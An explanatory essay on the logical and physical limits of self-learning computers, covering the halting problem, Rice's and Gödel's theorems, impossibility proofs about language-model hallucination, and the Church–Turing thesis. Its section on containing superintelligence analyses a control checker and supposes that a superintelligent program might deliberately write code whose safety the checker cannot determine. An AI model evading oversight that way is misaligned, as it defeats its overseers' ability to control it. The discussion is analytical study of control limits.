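# Physical and computability limits on what a self-learning computer can achieve

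## Kinds of limit and how to state the question

The limits of computation are the bounds that mathematics and physics place on what any computing machine can do, whatever its design. Mathematicians proved the first ones in the 1930s, before electronic computers existed, by showing that some precisely worded questions have no general method of solution. From the 1960s, physicists added others by working out how much energy, time and space a step of computation needs. These bounds also apply to machines that learn, which have renewed interest in the subject because a machine that keeps improving itself can look exempt. Such a machine still follows fixed rules when it changes itself, as the mathematician Alan Turing explained in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). The bounds differ greatly in how much they matter, from those that would stop even a machine the size of a galaxy to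 those that depend only on this year's budget.

### What a self-learning computer is

A self-learning computer is a machine whose program or parameters (stored numbers that affect what the program does) change in response to data or to its own results. A spam filter that adjusts its word scores each time a user marks a message is a small example. A language model in training is a larger one, since billions of its parameters change slightly after each batch of text.

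The definition also covers machines that rewrite their own way of learning. Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) calls a learner's changeable parts its policy, and whatever changes the policy its learning algorithm. The policy is self-modifying when it includes changeable parts of the learning algorithm. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) discusses a working example, the Darwin Gödel Machine. This software-writing program edits its own code, archives the variants and scores them on benchmark tests, while its underlying language model stays fixed.

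All of these are measured against the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a finite table of rules and a memory tape of unlimited length. At each step it reads one symbol, writes one symbol and moves one cell along. A function is computable if some Turing machine always finishes with the right answer. A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no single program answers every instance of it correctly. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine when given a description of it as data.

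### Why learning does not take a machine outside the class

Turing noted that a learning machine looks paradoxical, because learning seems to change the machine's rules of operation, yet those rules should describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. In his account, the underlying rules stay fixed, and learning changes rules "of a rather less pretentious kind", which are stored in memory and which the machine carries out by following the underlying rules.

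A three-line program is enough to see this happen. The machine holds a guess w and a step size r, and has to learn a number from repeated examples:

1. Subtract w from the example to get the error.
2. If the error is smaller than the previous one, double r.
3. Add r times the error to w.

If w starts at 0, r starts at 0.25, and every example is 8, the errors are 8, 6, 3 and 0. The guess goes from 0 to 2, then 5, then 8, while the step size rises from 0.25 to 1. The machine has learned the number and changed how fast it learns, without any change to its three lines of code. Anyone could work out the whole history by hand from the starting values and the data. To let the machine replace the doubling rule, a programmer would store that rule as text in memory and have the fixed program carry out whatever text is stored there.

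Lu gives the general version. The learner's complete state at any moment fits in one finite string, which includes the part that solves problems, its stored data, the training procedure, the tests it applies to itself, the part that proposes improvements, and the log of what has happened so far. Each step of the learner turns that string into another string. If each step is computable, a single fixed Turing machine can start from the first string, apply the step repeatedly, and stop when the learner would have stopped. The machine gives the same output as the learner on every input, so it can decide any question the learner can. The number of revisions does not have to be known in advance, and improvers that improve improvers are just more text in the string. Self-editing programs can easily meet the condition that each step is computable, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026)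 proves for scripts that replace stretches of a program's own text. Both papers are recent preprints, but the argument rests on Turing's universal machine and has been in textbooks for decades.

Simulation also adds fairly little running time. A universal machine with several tapes can reproduce N steps of another machine in roughly N log N steps, times a constant that depends on the machine it simulates.

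A finite training set, however large, does not change what a self-learning computer can compute, because a programmer could write the whole set into the fixed program beforehand. Random choices change little. If a program flips 20 coins and gives the right answer more often than not, a fixed machine can run it on all 1,048,576 sequences of flips and take the majority answer. Unending access to a source whose answers are not computable would matter, but according to Lu, the learner could then decide only what a Turing machine with the same source could decide. Whether nature contains such a source is a question for physics.

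The one real loophole is a learner that never stops running. *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test* (2012) describes one that keeps a table of which programs in a finite list eventually halt (the halting problem, undecidable in general). It starts with "no" everywhere, runs every program for longer and longer, and changes an entry to "yes" whenever a program finishes. The table eventually becomes entirely correct, but no general method can determine when. Lu proves that if a computable rule could always determine when to stop and trust the answer, the question would have been decidable.

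People often take the simulation argument to prove more than it does. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* (2015) offers an informal proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, it could solve it after all, which is a contradiction. This proof depends on what "cannot" means. If it covers everything the program could ever turn itself into, the conclusion merely repeats the assumption. If it means "cannot within an hour", there is no contradiction, because the program may spend a week finding a quicker method and then finish in a minute. Lu's own example is a program that stores the answers it has already worked out in a growing table. It gets faster over an ever wider range of inputs while remaining a Turing machine. The simulation argument limits which tasks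 a program can compute, but sets no limit on speed, accuracy or usefulness within those tasks.

### Bits, operations and growth rates

A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives, so n bits can distinguish 2^n possibilities. Turing likewise defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in. A wheel that clicks between three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits, and the Manchester computer of 1950 had about 165,000.

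Entropy extends this count to things whose state is partly unknown. It is the average number of bits needed to learn the exact state. A fair coin hidden under a cup has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. For a lump of matter, the possible states are the possible arrangements of all its particles, and physicists measure the entropy in joules per kelvin, where one bit equals 9.57 × 10^-24. Multiplying that figure by the temperature gives the Landauer limit, the least heat released when a machine erases one bit.

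An operation is one elementary step of computation, but sources disagree about what counts as one. It may be a bit flip, the action of a single logic gate, or a FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part at a stated precision. FLOP/s is the number of FLOPs done per second. These operations differ greatly in size. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers by the schoolbook method takes 64 one-bit products plus the additions, and several hundred gates in all. Comparing a physical limit in bit flips with a chip's rating in FLOP/s, without converting, therefore overstates the headroom (the ratio between a limit and what exists today) by a factor of 100 or more.

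The number of steps needed to solve a problem usually depends on the size of the input, n. Growth is polynomial if the number of steps is at most a fixed power of n, such as n², and exponential if adding one to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor. The table gives the time for each kind of growth on a machine that does 10^9 operations a second.

| n | n² steps | Time | 2^n steps | Time |
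|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |

Making a machine a million times faster helps a method that takes n² steps far more than one that takes 2^n steps. In the time the old machine took for n = 50, the new one can handle n = 50,000 with the n² method but only n = 70 with the 2^n method.

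Theorists usually count a problem as feasible if it can be solved in polynomial time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes this convention and adds that some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time method. The convention is only a rough guide for small inputs. At n = 50, a method that takes n^10 steps needs nearly ninety times as many steps as one that takes 2^n.

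### Five kinds of limit

Some limits are purely logical. Suppose a parent has to announce each morning which of two shirts a child will wear, and the child listens and then puts on the other one. More intelligence or time to think wouldn't help the parent, because the announcement itself makes the prediction false. Undecidable problems arise from the same kind of loop, so even a machine with unlimited time and memory can't solve them.

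Computational difficulty is a different kind of limit, where a correct method exists but takes too long. Finding the best order for 20 guests along one side of a table by trying every order, at a billion a second, takes 77 years. With 25 guests it takes nearly 500 million years. A better method may exist for a given problem, and for many famous problems nobody has proved otherwise, so the limit is conditional on an unproved assumption.

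No amount of computing makes up for missing information. If a friend tosses a fair coin and covers it, thinking harder will not reveal which side is up. Lu's precise statement of the principle is that if two situations look identical through every observation available to the machine but call for different answers, no rule gets both right. The limit also applies to learning. Turing pointed out that a teacher who communicates only by rewards and punishments conveys at most one bit of information with each, so a learner needs at least 20 of them to pick out one possibility in a million.

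Physical law sets limits that no design can avoid. Speech on a telephone call relayed by a satellite in geostationary orbit arrives about a quarter of a second late, because the signal has to travel about 72,000 kilometres and cannot go faster than light. The same limit applies inside a computer, where a signal travels at most 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second.

Most limits that people meet in daily life come from engineering and cost. A phone needs charging every night because of the batteries and chips that manufacturers can make at a price buyers will pay, not because physics limits a charge to one day. An engineering ceiling is the best that a given technology is estimated to reach. It is usually far below the physical bound, and it changes with the technology.

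A self-improving computer may find a faster method for a difficult problem, gather data it lacked, or design a cheaper chip, but it cannot overcome a logical limit or a physical law. Some tasks also have a maximum level of performance. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, which is completely solved, so a program with the full solution has nothing left to improve.

### What to settle before estimating

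An estimate of a limit means little until its author has answered five questions:

- Which task is the machine to do, and what counts as success?
- Must the answer be exact, or is a close one good enough?
- Must it be right on every input, or only on typical ones?
- How much time, matter and energy may the machine use, and what data or outside help does it get?
- Is the answer wanted an upper bound or a forecast?

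Lu expresses most of this as P(s, b, D, E), the expected performance of a machine in state s, with budget b, on tasks drawn from a distribution D, with external support E. A claim that leaves out b or D usually has no definite truth value.

Whether a question concerns every input or only typical ones is easy to overlook, but it can change the answer completely. In one of Lu's experiments, learners had to work out a hidden yes-or-no rule from labelled examples, 99 percent of them from a narrow family of inputs and 1 percent from the full range. After an average of 24 examples, all 600 learners had error rates of at most 2 percent on that mixture, with a mean of 0.35 percent. Another group had to collect enough examples to guarantee the right answer on every possible input. They used about 47 examples each, but only 4.83 percent of them succeeded within the allowance. Learners that knew the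 structure of the rule in advance and could choose their own questions reached the guarantee every time, with 12 examples. These small artificial tasks are weak evidence about large models, but the gap between the two standards is typical of learning problems.

An upper bound is a value that nothing can exceed, though it may be impossible to get near it. A forecast estimates what will happen. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) forecast "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. They multiply three yearly growth factors, 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithmic efficiency (how little computing a program needs for a fixed level of performance), and round the product of 11.25 down to 10. Ten years at that rate gives a factor of 10^10. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds. Over a decade,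 growth of 5 times a year gives about 10^7, and 20 times a year about 10^13. The laws of physics may allow all of these numbers, but they don't guarantee any of them.

Turing's 1950 paper contains both a proven limit and a prediction. He cited the theorem that every digital computer will answer some questions about machines wrongly or not at all. He also predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of 10^9 bits would do well at imitating a person in conversation. The theorem would hold even if the prediction had failed.

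### "A computer could solve anything"

The claim sounds like a single statement that is either true or false. With the five questions answered, it becomes several.

| What the claim might mean | Answer | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| One program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question about what other programs will do | No, proved | Logic |
| A computer with unlimited time and memory can play perfect chess | Yes, since chess is a finite game | No limit applies |
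| A computer can find perfect chess by examining every legal position, at 10^18 a second | Not in practice: about 10^19 years | Difficulty of this method; a shortcut is not ruled out |
| A computer can beat the best human chess players | Yes, for decades | Experience |
| A computer can call a hidden fair coin toss correctly more than half the time | No | Missing information |
| A computer will do most office work for less than a human wage by 2035 | Unknown | Engineering and cost, so only a forecast is possible |

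The three chess rows concern the same game and differ only in the standard of play and the budget. Many public arguments about the limits of machines go wrong by using evidence about one row to answer the question in another. Some writers cite an undecidable problem as a reason computers will not do office work, and others take a chess champion's defeat as a sign that nothing is out of reach.

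## Testing claims that rest on undecidable problems

No computer can solve an undecidable problem in every case, even with unlimited time and memory, so these problems appeal to people who want to prove that a machine will never do something. Nearly all such arguments rely on a result that Turing and the logician Alonzo Church reached independently in 1936. Most mistakes in these arguments come from overlooking what that result assumes.

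### The halting problem

The halting problem asks whether a given program, started on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Simply running the program is half a method. If it stops, the answer is yes, but if it is still running after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never. No program can supply the other half in every case, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Halts. It takes the text of any program p and any input x, always finishes, and correctly answers whether p stops on x.
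2. Use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of a program p. Contrary first calls Halts to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text as input. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. Run Contrary on its own text.
4. If Halts answers that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Halts answers that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. Halts is wrong in both cases.

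Contrary does the opposite of whatever Halts predicts it will do. The argument doesn't depend on how Halts works, so it rules out every version, including one that a self-learning computer might write.

Suppose, for example, that a checker runs p for a million steps, then answers yes if p has stopped and no if it hasn't. The Contrary built from this checker has to run that whole simulation first, which takes more than a million steps. When the checker is given Contrary, it reaches its cut-off while Contrary is still running and answers no, but Contrary stops soon afterwards. A programmer could patch the checker to recognise this one program, but the patched checker would have a new Contrary.

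Undecidability means that no single program can correctly answer every question in an infinite family. The theorem does not identify any particular program whose halting no machine can determine. For any one program, the right answer is either "yes" or "no", so a one-line program that prints the right answer exists, even if nobody knows which word it should print.

### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

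Mathematicians extend the result to other questions by reduction, which means showing how to turn any halting question into a question of the new kind. One example is the question of whether a program will ever print "hello". Given a program T and an input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I, discards T's output, and then prints "hello". The new program prints "hello" exactly when T stops on I. A program that could answer every question about printing "hello" could therefore answer every halting question, which no program can do.

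The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised this trick in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single program can always tell which ones have it.

People often quote the theorem too broadly. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) states it for any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, but some of those properties are decidable, such as how many rules a machine has or whether it stops within a thousand steps on a given input. The theorem also requires the full range of programs, including those that never finish. If a timer ends every program after a thousand steps, the "hello" trick fails because the new program can't wait for T to stop.

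Gödel's first incompleteness theorem (1931) says that if a set of axioms and rules of proof can be checked by a computer, contains no contradiction, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from it. A slightly weaker version, for systems that prove only true statements, follows from the undecidability of the halting problem. Arithmetic can express the claim that a given program stops, so a computer could search all possible proofs, shortest first, until it found one showing that the program stops or one showing that it doesn't. If one of the two always existed, this search would solve the halting problem. So at least one program runs forever even though the system contains no proof that it does.

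Adding an unprovable statement as a new axiom settles that statement, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies again to the larger system. The physicist Roger Penrose has used the theorem to argue that human minds go beyond computation, but by itself it limits only what a given set of axioms can prove.

### Four checks

An argument of the form "this is undecidable, so no machine can do it" may be sound, but it has to pass four checks:

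1. Find the reduction. Somebody should have shown how to turn any halting question into an instance of the task. Without that, "undecidable" is only another word for "difficult".
2. Check whether the argument needs all inputs. The theorem rules out a program that is right about every program anyone could write. The task may involve only a small and well-behaved part of them.
3. Check whether memory and time are unbounded. If either has a fixed limit, the question is usually decidable, and the obstacle is the cost.
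4. Ask what kind of answer the task allows. An approximate answer, an occasional "don't know", or a rule that excludes awkward inputs may be acceptable, and each of these can remove the obstacle.

Some claims contradict the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. If a company advertises a tool that finds every endless loop in any program, however much memory the program uses, and never raises a false alarm, we know the advertisement is false without testing the product. The proof doesn't support the claim that computers will never do office work, because nobody has reduced the halting problem to office tasks such as answering letters. Genewein and colleagues list Gödel's theorem and the halting problem among the limits on any superintelligence, but add that such limits don't easily show whether a concrete feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

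### A program with bounded memory

Every computer ever built has finite memory, so the third check matters in practice. If a program has n bits of memory in total, including the record of which instruction comes next, it can be in at most 2^n states. If it also receives no input after it starts, each state fully determines the next, so a program that returns to an earlier state will repeat the same cycle forever. Such a program must have repeated a state if it is still running after 2^n steps, and it will never stop. A checker can therefore determine whether the program halts by running it for up to 2^n steps and counting them.

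For a program with 20 bits, this takes at most 1,048,576 steps, or about a millisecond at 10^9 steps a second. For a program with one kilobyte (8,192 bits), the maximum is about 10^2466 steps, more than any computer will ever carry out.

Contrary does not rule out this checker. The checker has to hold a copy of the program's memory as well as its own counter, so it uses more than n bits. Any version of Contrary that contains the checker also uses more than n bits, so it is not one of the programs the checker has to handle.

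Whether a program with bounded memory halts is therefore decidable, but no known general method runs much faster than exponential time. This limit is less certain than undecidability because nobody has proved that a much faster method is impossible.

Even this much computation is needed only in the worst case. Suppose a program stores a whole number in its kilobyte and subtracts 1 until the number reaches zero. Running it could take about 10^2466 steps, but the proof that it stops is short. The number gets smaller with each subtraction and cannot go below zero. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, relies on arguments like this one. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, it works only for very restricted classes of programs, but engineers have used it where safety is critical, such as in train scheduling.

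Proving whether a program halts can also be very hard when the program is very small. There are about 17 trillion possible rule tables for a Turing machine with five states and two symbols. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2016, about 40 of these machines seemed to run forever on a blank tape, but nobody had proved it. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the last of them in 2024 and checked the proof by computer. The longest-running machine that halts takes 47,176,870 steps. Nobody has settled all the six-state machines, and no single program can settle the machines for every number of states.

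### What learning adds

A fixed program can simulate a self-learning computer, so learning does not get around the theorem as it stands. Learning does help if the machine may change its answer. In 1965, E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied machines that keep answering the same question forever and only have to be right from some point on. Mathematicians call this deciding a question in the limit.

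The never-ending learner that keeps a table of which programs halt meets this standard. It changes each answer at most once, from "no" to "yes", but it can't determine whether a "no" is final.

For small programs, the wait needed to tell whether they halt can be known. Any five-state Turing machine still running after 47,176,870 steps will never halt, so a computer that has run them all for that long can treat its answers about them as final. But the wait needed grows faster than any computable function of the number of states, because a program that could compute a long enough wait for every size would solve the halting problem.

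Even this kind of learner cannot answer some questions, such as whether an arbitrary program stops on every possible input. No finite number of successful runs proves that it does, and a run that hasn't finished yet doesn't prove the opposite.

How much this helps depends on when the answer has to be final. A scientific field can work for decades with conclusions it later corrects, but someone who must decide today whether to start a dangerous program can't wait for an answer to settle at some unknown time.

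### Whether a program is harmful

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem to superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2021. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict that its program will harm people, and lets it run otherwise. The strategy depends on a checker that decides, for any program and input, whether running the program would do harm.

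Their reduction has the same form as the "hello" example. For any program T and input I, it constructs a program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

This proof is correct. No program can sort all possible programs into harmful and harmless without error. But this has little to do with superintelligence, since the same proof works for any general-purpose programming language with one harmful command. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can detect every computer virus without false alarms. Virus scanners still became a large industry, because customers accepted programs that caught most viruses.

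The proof needs unlimited memory, so on real hardware the question is decidable in principle, but deciding it by checking every possible memory state is impractical even for a kilobyte. The fourth check weakens the claim more, because the definition of containment allows no false alarms. A cautious checker can block every program that it fails to prove harmless. If its definition of harm is right, nothing harmful gets through, but some harmless programs are blocked too. Engineers can reduce that number by writing programs in a form that makes their harmlessness easy to prove.

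Preventing harm may not require predicting it. In the model behind the proof, harm comes from an explicit operation, so a guard could let the program run and block that operation when the program attempts it, much as an operating system refuses access to a protected file. Real harmful actions aren't labelled as harmful, and recognising them may be extremely hard, but that difficulty doesn't come from the halting problem.

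Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, arguing that restricted programs would be useless for the problems people want a superintelligence to solve. Problems such as epidemics and climate change, they say, call for a general-purpose language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as input. That worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't support it. Any given checker will fail to settle some programs in a general-purpose language, but many others are easy to prove safe, and the theorem doesn't show which kind a useful superintelligence would be.

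They also concede that people run billions of phone and computer programs with no formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that none of them will start a war. They doubt that this confidence carries over to superintelligence. The strongest reason for their doubt is that ordinary programs don't look for weaknesses in the checker, whereas a superintelligent one might deliberately write code whose safety the checker can't determine. A checker that blocks all such code would still be safe, though it might block nearly everything worth running.

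The paper also argues, less convincingly, that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, because of Rice's theorem. This argument fails the second check, because an examiner has to assess one machine and does not need a method that works for all machines.

### Whether language models must state falsehoods

Language models sometimes present false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) argues that no improvement in design or training can eliminate it. Its main proof uses the trick behind Contrary directly, instead of reducing the halting problem to another problem.

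They treat a model as a program that gives one answer to every question, and the truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every question. They then list all the models in some family, at every stage of their training, along with all possible questions, and construct a truth that contradicts every model somewhere. Here is a small version in which all the answers are numbers:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
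|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 7 | **3** |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Each number in the bottom row differs from the bold number above it, so every model gets at least one question wrong. The numbers also meet a stronger condition, that the true answer to question k differs from the answers of all models from 0 to k. Model 0 is therefore wrong about every question, model 1 about every question from question 1 onwards, and so on, so each model in the infinite list makes infinitely many errors. Xu and colleagues also prove the result for any single computable model, and note that it resembles a theorem Gold published in 1967 about learning from examples.

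The theorem shows that no single learner can succeed whatever the truth is. It does not show that some questions have no answer a machine could find, because a program can compute the constructed truth by running the models.

The proof's weak point is that it defines the truth after the models are fixed. It shows that for each model there is some possible truth that the model gets wrong, but it doesn't show that the facts of the actual world are of that kind. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one. That doesn't answer the objection, because the constructed truth need not describe anything a person would ever ask about.

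The paper acknowledges other restrictions. A model can avoid errors by never answering, and the main theorem does not apply to models that get help from databases or other tools. It also does not explain errors on problems within a model's abilities. These include most of the errors that trouble users, such as a wrong date of birth, which a short list of facts could correct.

Two papers use the halting problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that must answer yes or no when asked whether any given program halts. If the model were wrong about only finitely many programs, a programmer could store the right answers for those programs in a table, use the model for all the others, and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The model must therefore make infinitely many errors. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*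 (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that assign probabilities to their answers, by treating whichever answer has a probability above one half as the model's answer.

Both proofs are sound, and both assume that the model may not answer "I don't know". A model will never make a false claim about halting if it runs the program for a million steps, reports that the program stops only if it has seen it stop, and otherwise says that it could not find out.

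Mohsin and colleagues restate the theorem about infinitely many errors, but at question k their proof contradicts the model whose number is the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof contradicts each model only once rather than infinitely many times. The construction by Xu and colleagues does establish the theorem. Shi and colleagues offer an "absolute escape" in which the model looks its answers up in an outside source. They represent this source as an oracle that already holds every correct answer, so copying from it produces no errors, but no real database contains the answers to all halting questions.

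*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the most effective reply to this family of proofs. It accepts the theorem and strengthens it, showing that a single truth can make every possible language model err on infinitely many inputs. It then proves that a suitable training method can bring the probability of an error arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

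The two results are compatible because users may rarely ask any of an infinite set of questions. Suppose they ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question from number 30 onwards is wrong about infinitely many questions, but users will see an error only about once in a billion questions. Suzuki and colleagues also allow for questions that have no yes-or-no answer. For example, the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, and they count that as a correct answer.

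Their guarantee assumes nothing about the truth, so there may be no pattern to learn, and the training data may have to include nearly every question that users are likely to ask. With just 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible questions of 20 characters. The result therefore does not show that an affordable model will be reliable. It does support their conclusion that troublesome hallucination in practice comes from the data and the training method, which people can improve.

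Some impossibility claims about language models don't involve undecidability. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats the parts of a model as bidders competing to shape its answer. The paper proves that four desirable properties, including truthful reporting and giving the best answer the available knowledge supports, cannot all hold when the parts compete over a fact they share. Karpowicz counts unearned confidence as hallucination even when the answer is correct, and states that the result does not prove that every model or every query must fail. The four checks don't apply to this claim, which depends on whether the parts of real systems compete as the paper assumes.

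### Whether a universal problem solver makes sense

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person, has a coherent definition. One popular definition is a machine that can solve any problem, which Majumdar calls "either mathematically impossible or conceptually empty". Taken literally, "any problem" includes questions about whether a given program will ever halt, and no machine can answer all of those correctly. If someone narrows the range of problems until success becomes possible, Majumdar argues, the definition's meaning comes entirely from the chosen range, and "universal" only means competent within it.

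No machine can answer every question exactly without ever abstaining, but restricting a claim to fewer problems doesn't make it empty. Turing's universal machine is universal only for computable functions, and it became one of the most useful ideas of the twentieth century. "Any task that people now do for pay" is also a restricted range of problems, and whether a machine could handle it would matter a great deal.

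Generality can also be defined by average performance. Genewein and colleagues base their account of intelligence on a score that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones, so a machine can score well while failing at many tasks. A drawback is that neither the score nor AIXI, the ideal agent that would maximise it, is computable. Majumdar could also object that somebody has to choose the weights, and that a different choice would change the score. That is true, and it supports the paper's main recommendation that any claim of generality should state the tasks, how often each comes up, and the resources allowed.

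Majumdar then uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can certify which agents are AGIs, even under the paper's more careful definition. The third check reveals a gap in this argument, because the definition covers only agents that stay within fixed budgets of computing, memory and time, while Rice's theorem depends on including programs that may run forever. Suppose the definition requires success on at least 90 percent of 1,000 listed tasks, with up to 10^12 operations for each. A certifying program could run all of them in 10^15 operations, or about 12 days at 10^9 a second. If there were infinitely many tasks, testing a random sample of 10,000 would normally give the success rate to within one percentage point. A different proof might still rule out exact certification for some infinite collections of tasks, but Rice's theorem alone does not.

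The gap matters because Majumdar concludes that recursive self-improvement is ill-posed if the machine has to verify that its modified successor is an AGI. Self-improving programs can work without that verification. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on benchmark scores, and Majumdar accepts that an agent can improve on finite tests without certifying anything. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof, but only that each change to its own code is worth making. It skips any change whose value it can't prove, so incompleteness may make it miss some good changes while still letting it make others.

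## Testing claims that minds or physics go beyond computation

The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no Turing machine can solve it. This limit applies to people and physical devices only if a Turing machine can reproduce whatever they do, which some philosophers and physicists deny. If they are right about minds, no self-learning computer will ever fully match a mathematician. An engineer might one day build a machine that solves the halting problem if they are right about physics.

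### The Church–Turing thesis and its physical form

The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that an effective method can. An effective method, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow with only pencil and paper to reach a result in finitely many steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains that a "computer" in the 1930s was a person who did such work for a living.

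Turing thought that nobody could prove the Church-Turing thesis, and he placed its status somewhere between a theorem and a definition. But the evidence for it is strong. Several mathematicians defined computability in very different ways, and their definitions all cover the same functions. Turing also analysed what a clerk does with pencil and paper, and showed that a machine can do each step. No one has found a counterexample.

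The physical Church-Turing thesis is a separate claim, that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The agreement among definitions of computability is not evidence for it, although some writers cite it as support, because those definitions describe what a person can calculate by following rules, not how magnets or black holes behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the physical thesis as an open question.

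Evidence that no physical device can compute anything a Turing machine can't has to come from physics. Every computing device built so far fits this claim. In 1980 Robin Gandy proved it for machines made of discrete parts, given a minimum size for the parts, a maximum speed for signals and a few similar conditions. His proof does not cover machines whose parts vary continuously, or some hypothetical devices that exploit general relativity.

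The boldest versions of the physical thesis probably fail simply because truly random processes can produce sequences that no program can generate. Suppose a detector next to a radioactive sample writes 1 for every second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If the decays are truly random and the detector runs forever, its output will almost certainly be such a sequence. But nobody could use it to answer a question of their choosing. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, therefore defends a modest version, which is the one that the limits of computers depend on. It covers only processes that a person could use to compute, which means the person can choose the input, read the output without error, repeat the run, and state beforehand which function the device computes.

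Undecidable questions about a physical system don't refute the physical thesis either. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues argued in 2025 that Gödel's theorem prevents any algorithm from simulating the universe. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Whether a starting pattern ever settles down is undecidable in general, but a laptop can still compute each step until it runs out of memory. Redden is less convincing when he blames the Church–Turing thesis for the lack of machines that exceed Turing machines, because that thesis is about what a person can calculate by following fixed rules.

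Replying to critics in *Reply to “Discussion on the Faizal-Krauss-Shabir-Marino Argument”* (2026), Faizal and his co-authors describe their argument as extending an older one "from mind to world". They hold that physical reality includes some truths that no algorithm can reach. To refute the physical thesis, they would need a system whose behaviour over a finite time no program could calculate, and a statement that a theory cannot prove is not such a system.

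### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The older argument comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961, and Penrose revived it in two books. Based on the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some program F produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that human mathematicians can, in principle, prove.
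2. Mathematicians know that F is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), because it contains only reasoning they trust.
3. By Gödel's theorem, if F is consistent, there is a true statement about whole numbers that F cannot prove. This "Gödel sentence" is equivalent to the claim that F does not prove it.
4. Mathematicians can therefore see that the Gödel sentence is true.
5. So they can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts step 1. The same reasoning applies to any other program, including F with its Gödel sentence added as an axiom, so no program matches them.

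The disputed premise is step 2. Without it, mathematicians know only that the Gödel sentence is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If mathematicians were equivalent to F, they could not prove their own consistency either, and nobody has shown that they can. Trusting their own reasoning does not prove it consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902.

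Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system would prove every statement. But our reasoning could contain a contradiction that no one has found. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also objected in 1967 that the program equivalent to a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence, let alone see that it is true.

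Penrose (1996) answers his critics with a newer argument. A mathematician supposes, without needing to know it is true, that a formal system F contains every method of proof open to human beings. Call this supposition "I am F". If it is true, F must be sound (it proves only truths), and so must F′, the system made by adding "I am F" to F. The Gödel sentence of F′ is then true, but F′ cannot prove it. Yet the mathematician has just derived that sentence from "I am F" by human reasoning, and F′ should be able to prove anything derived that way. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that the supposition is false.

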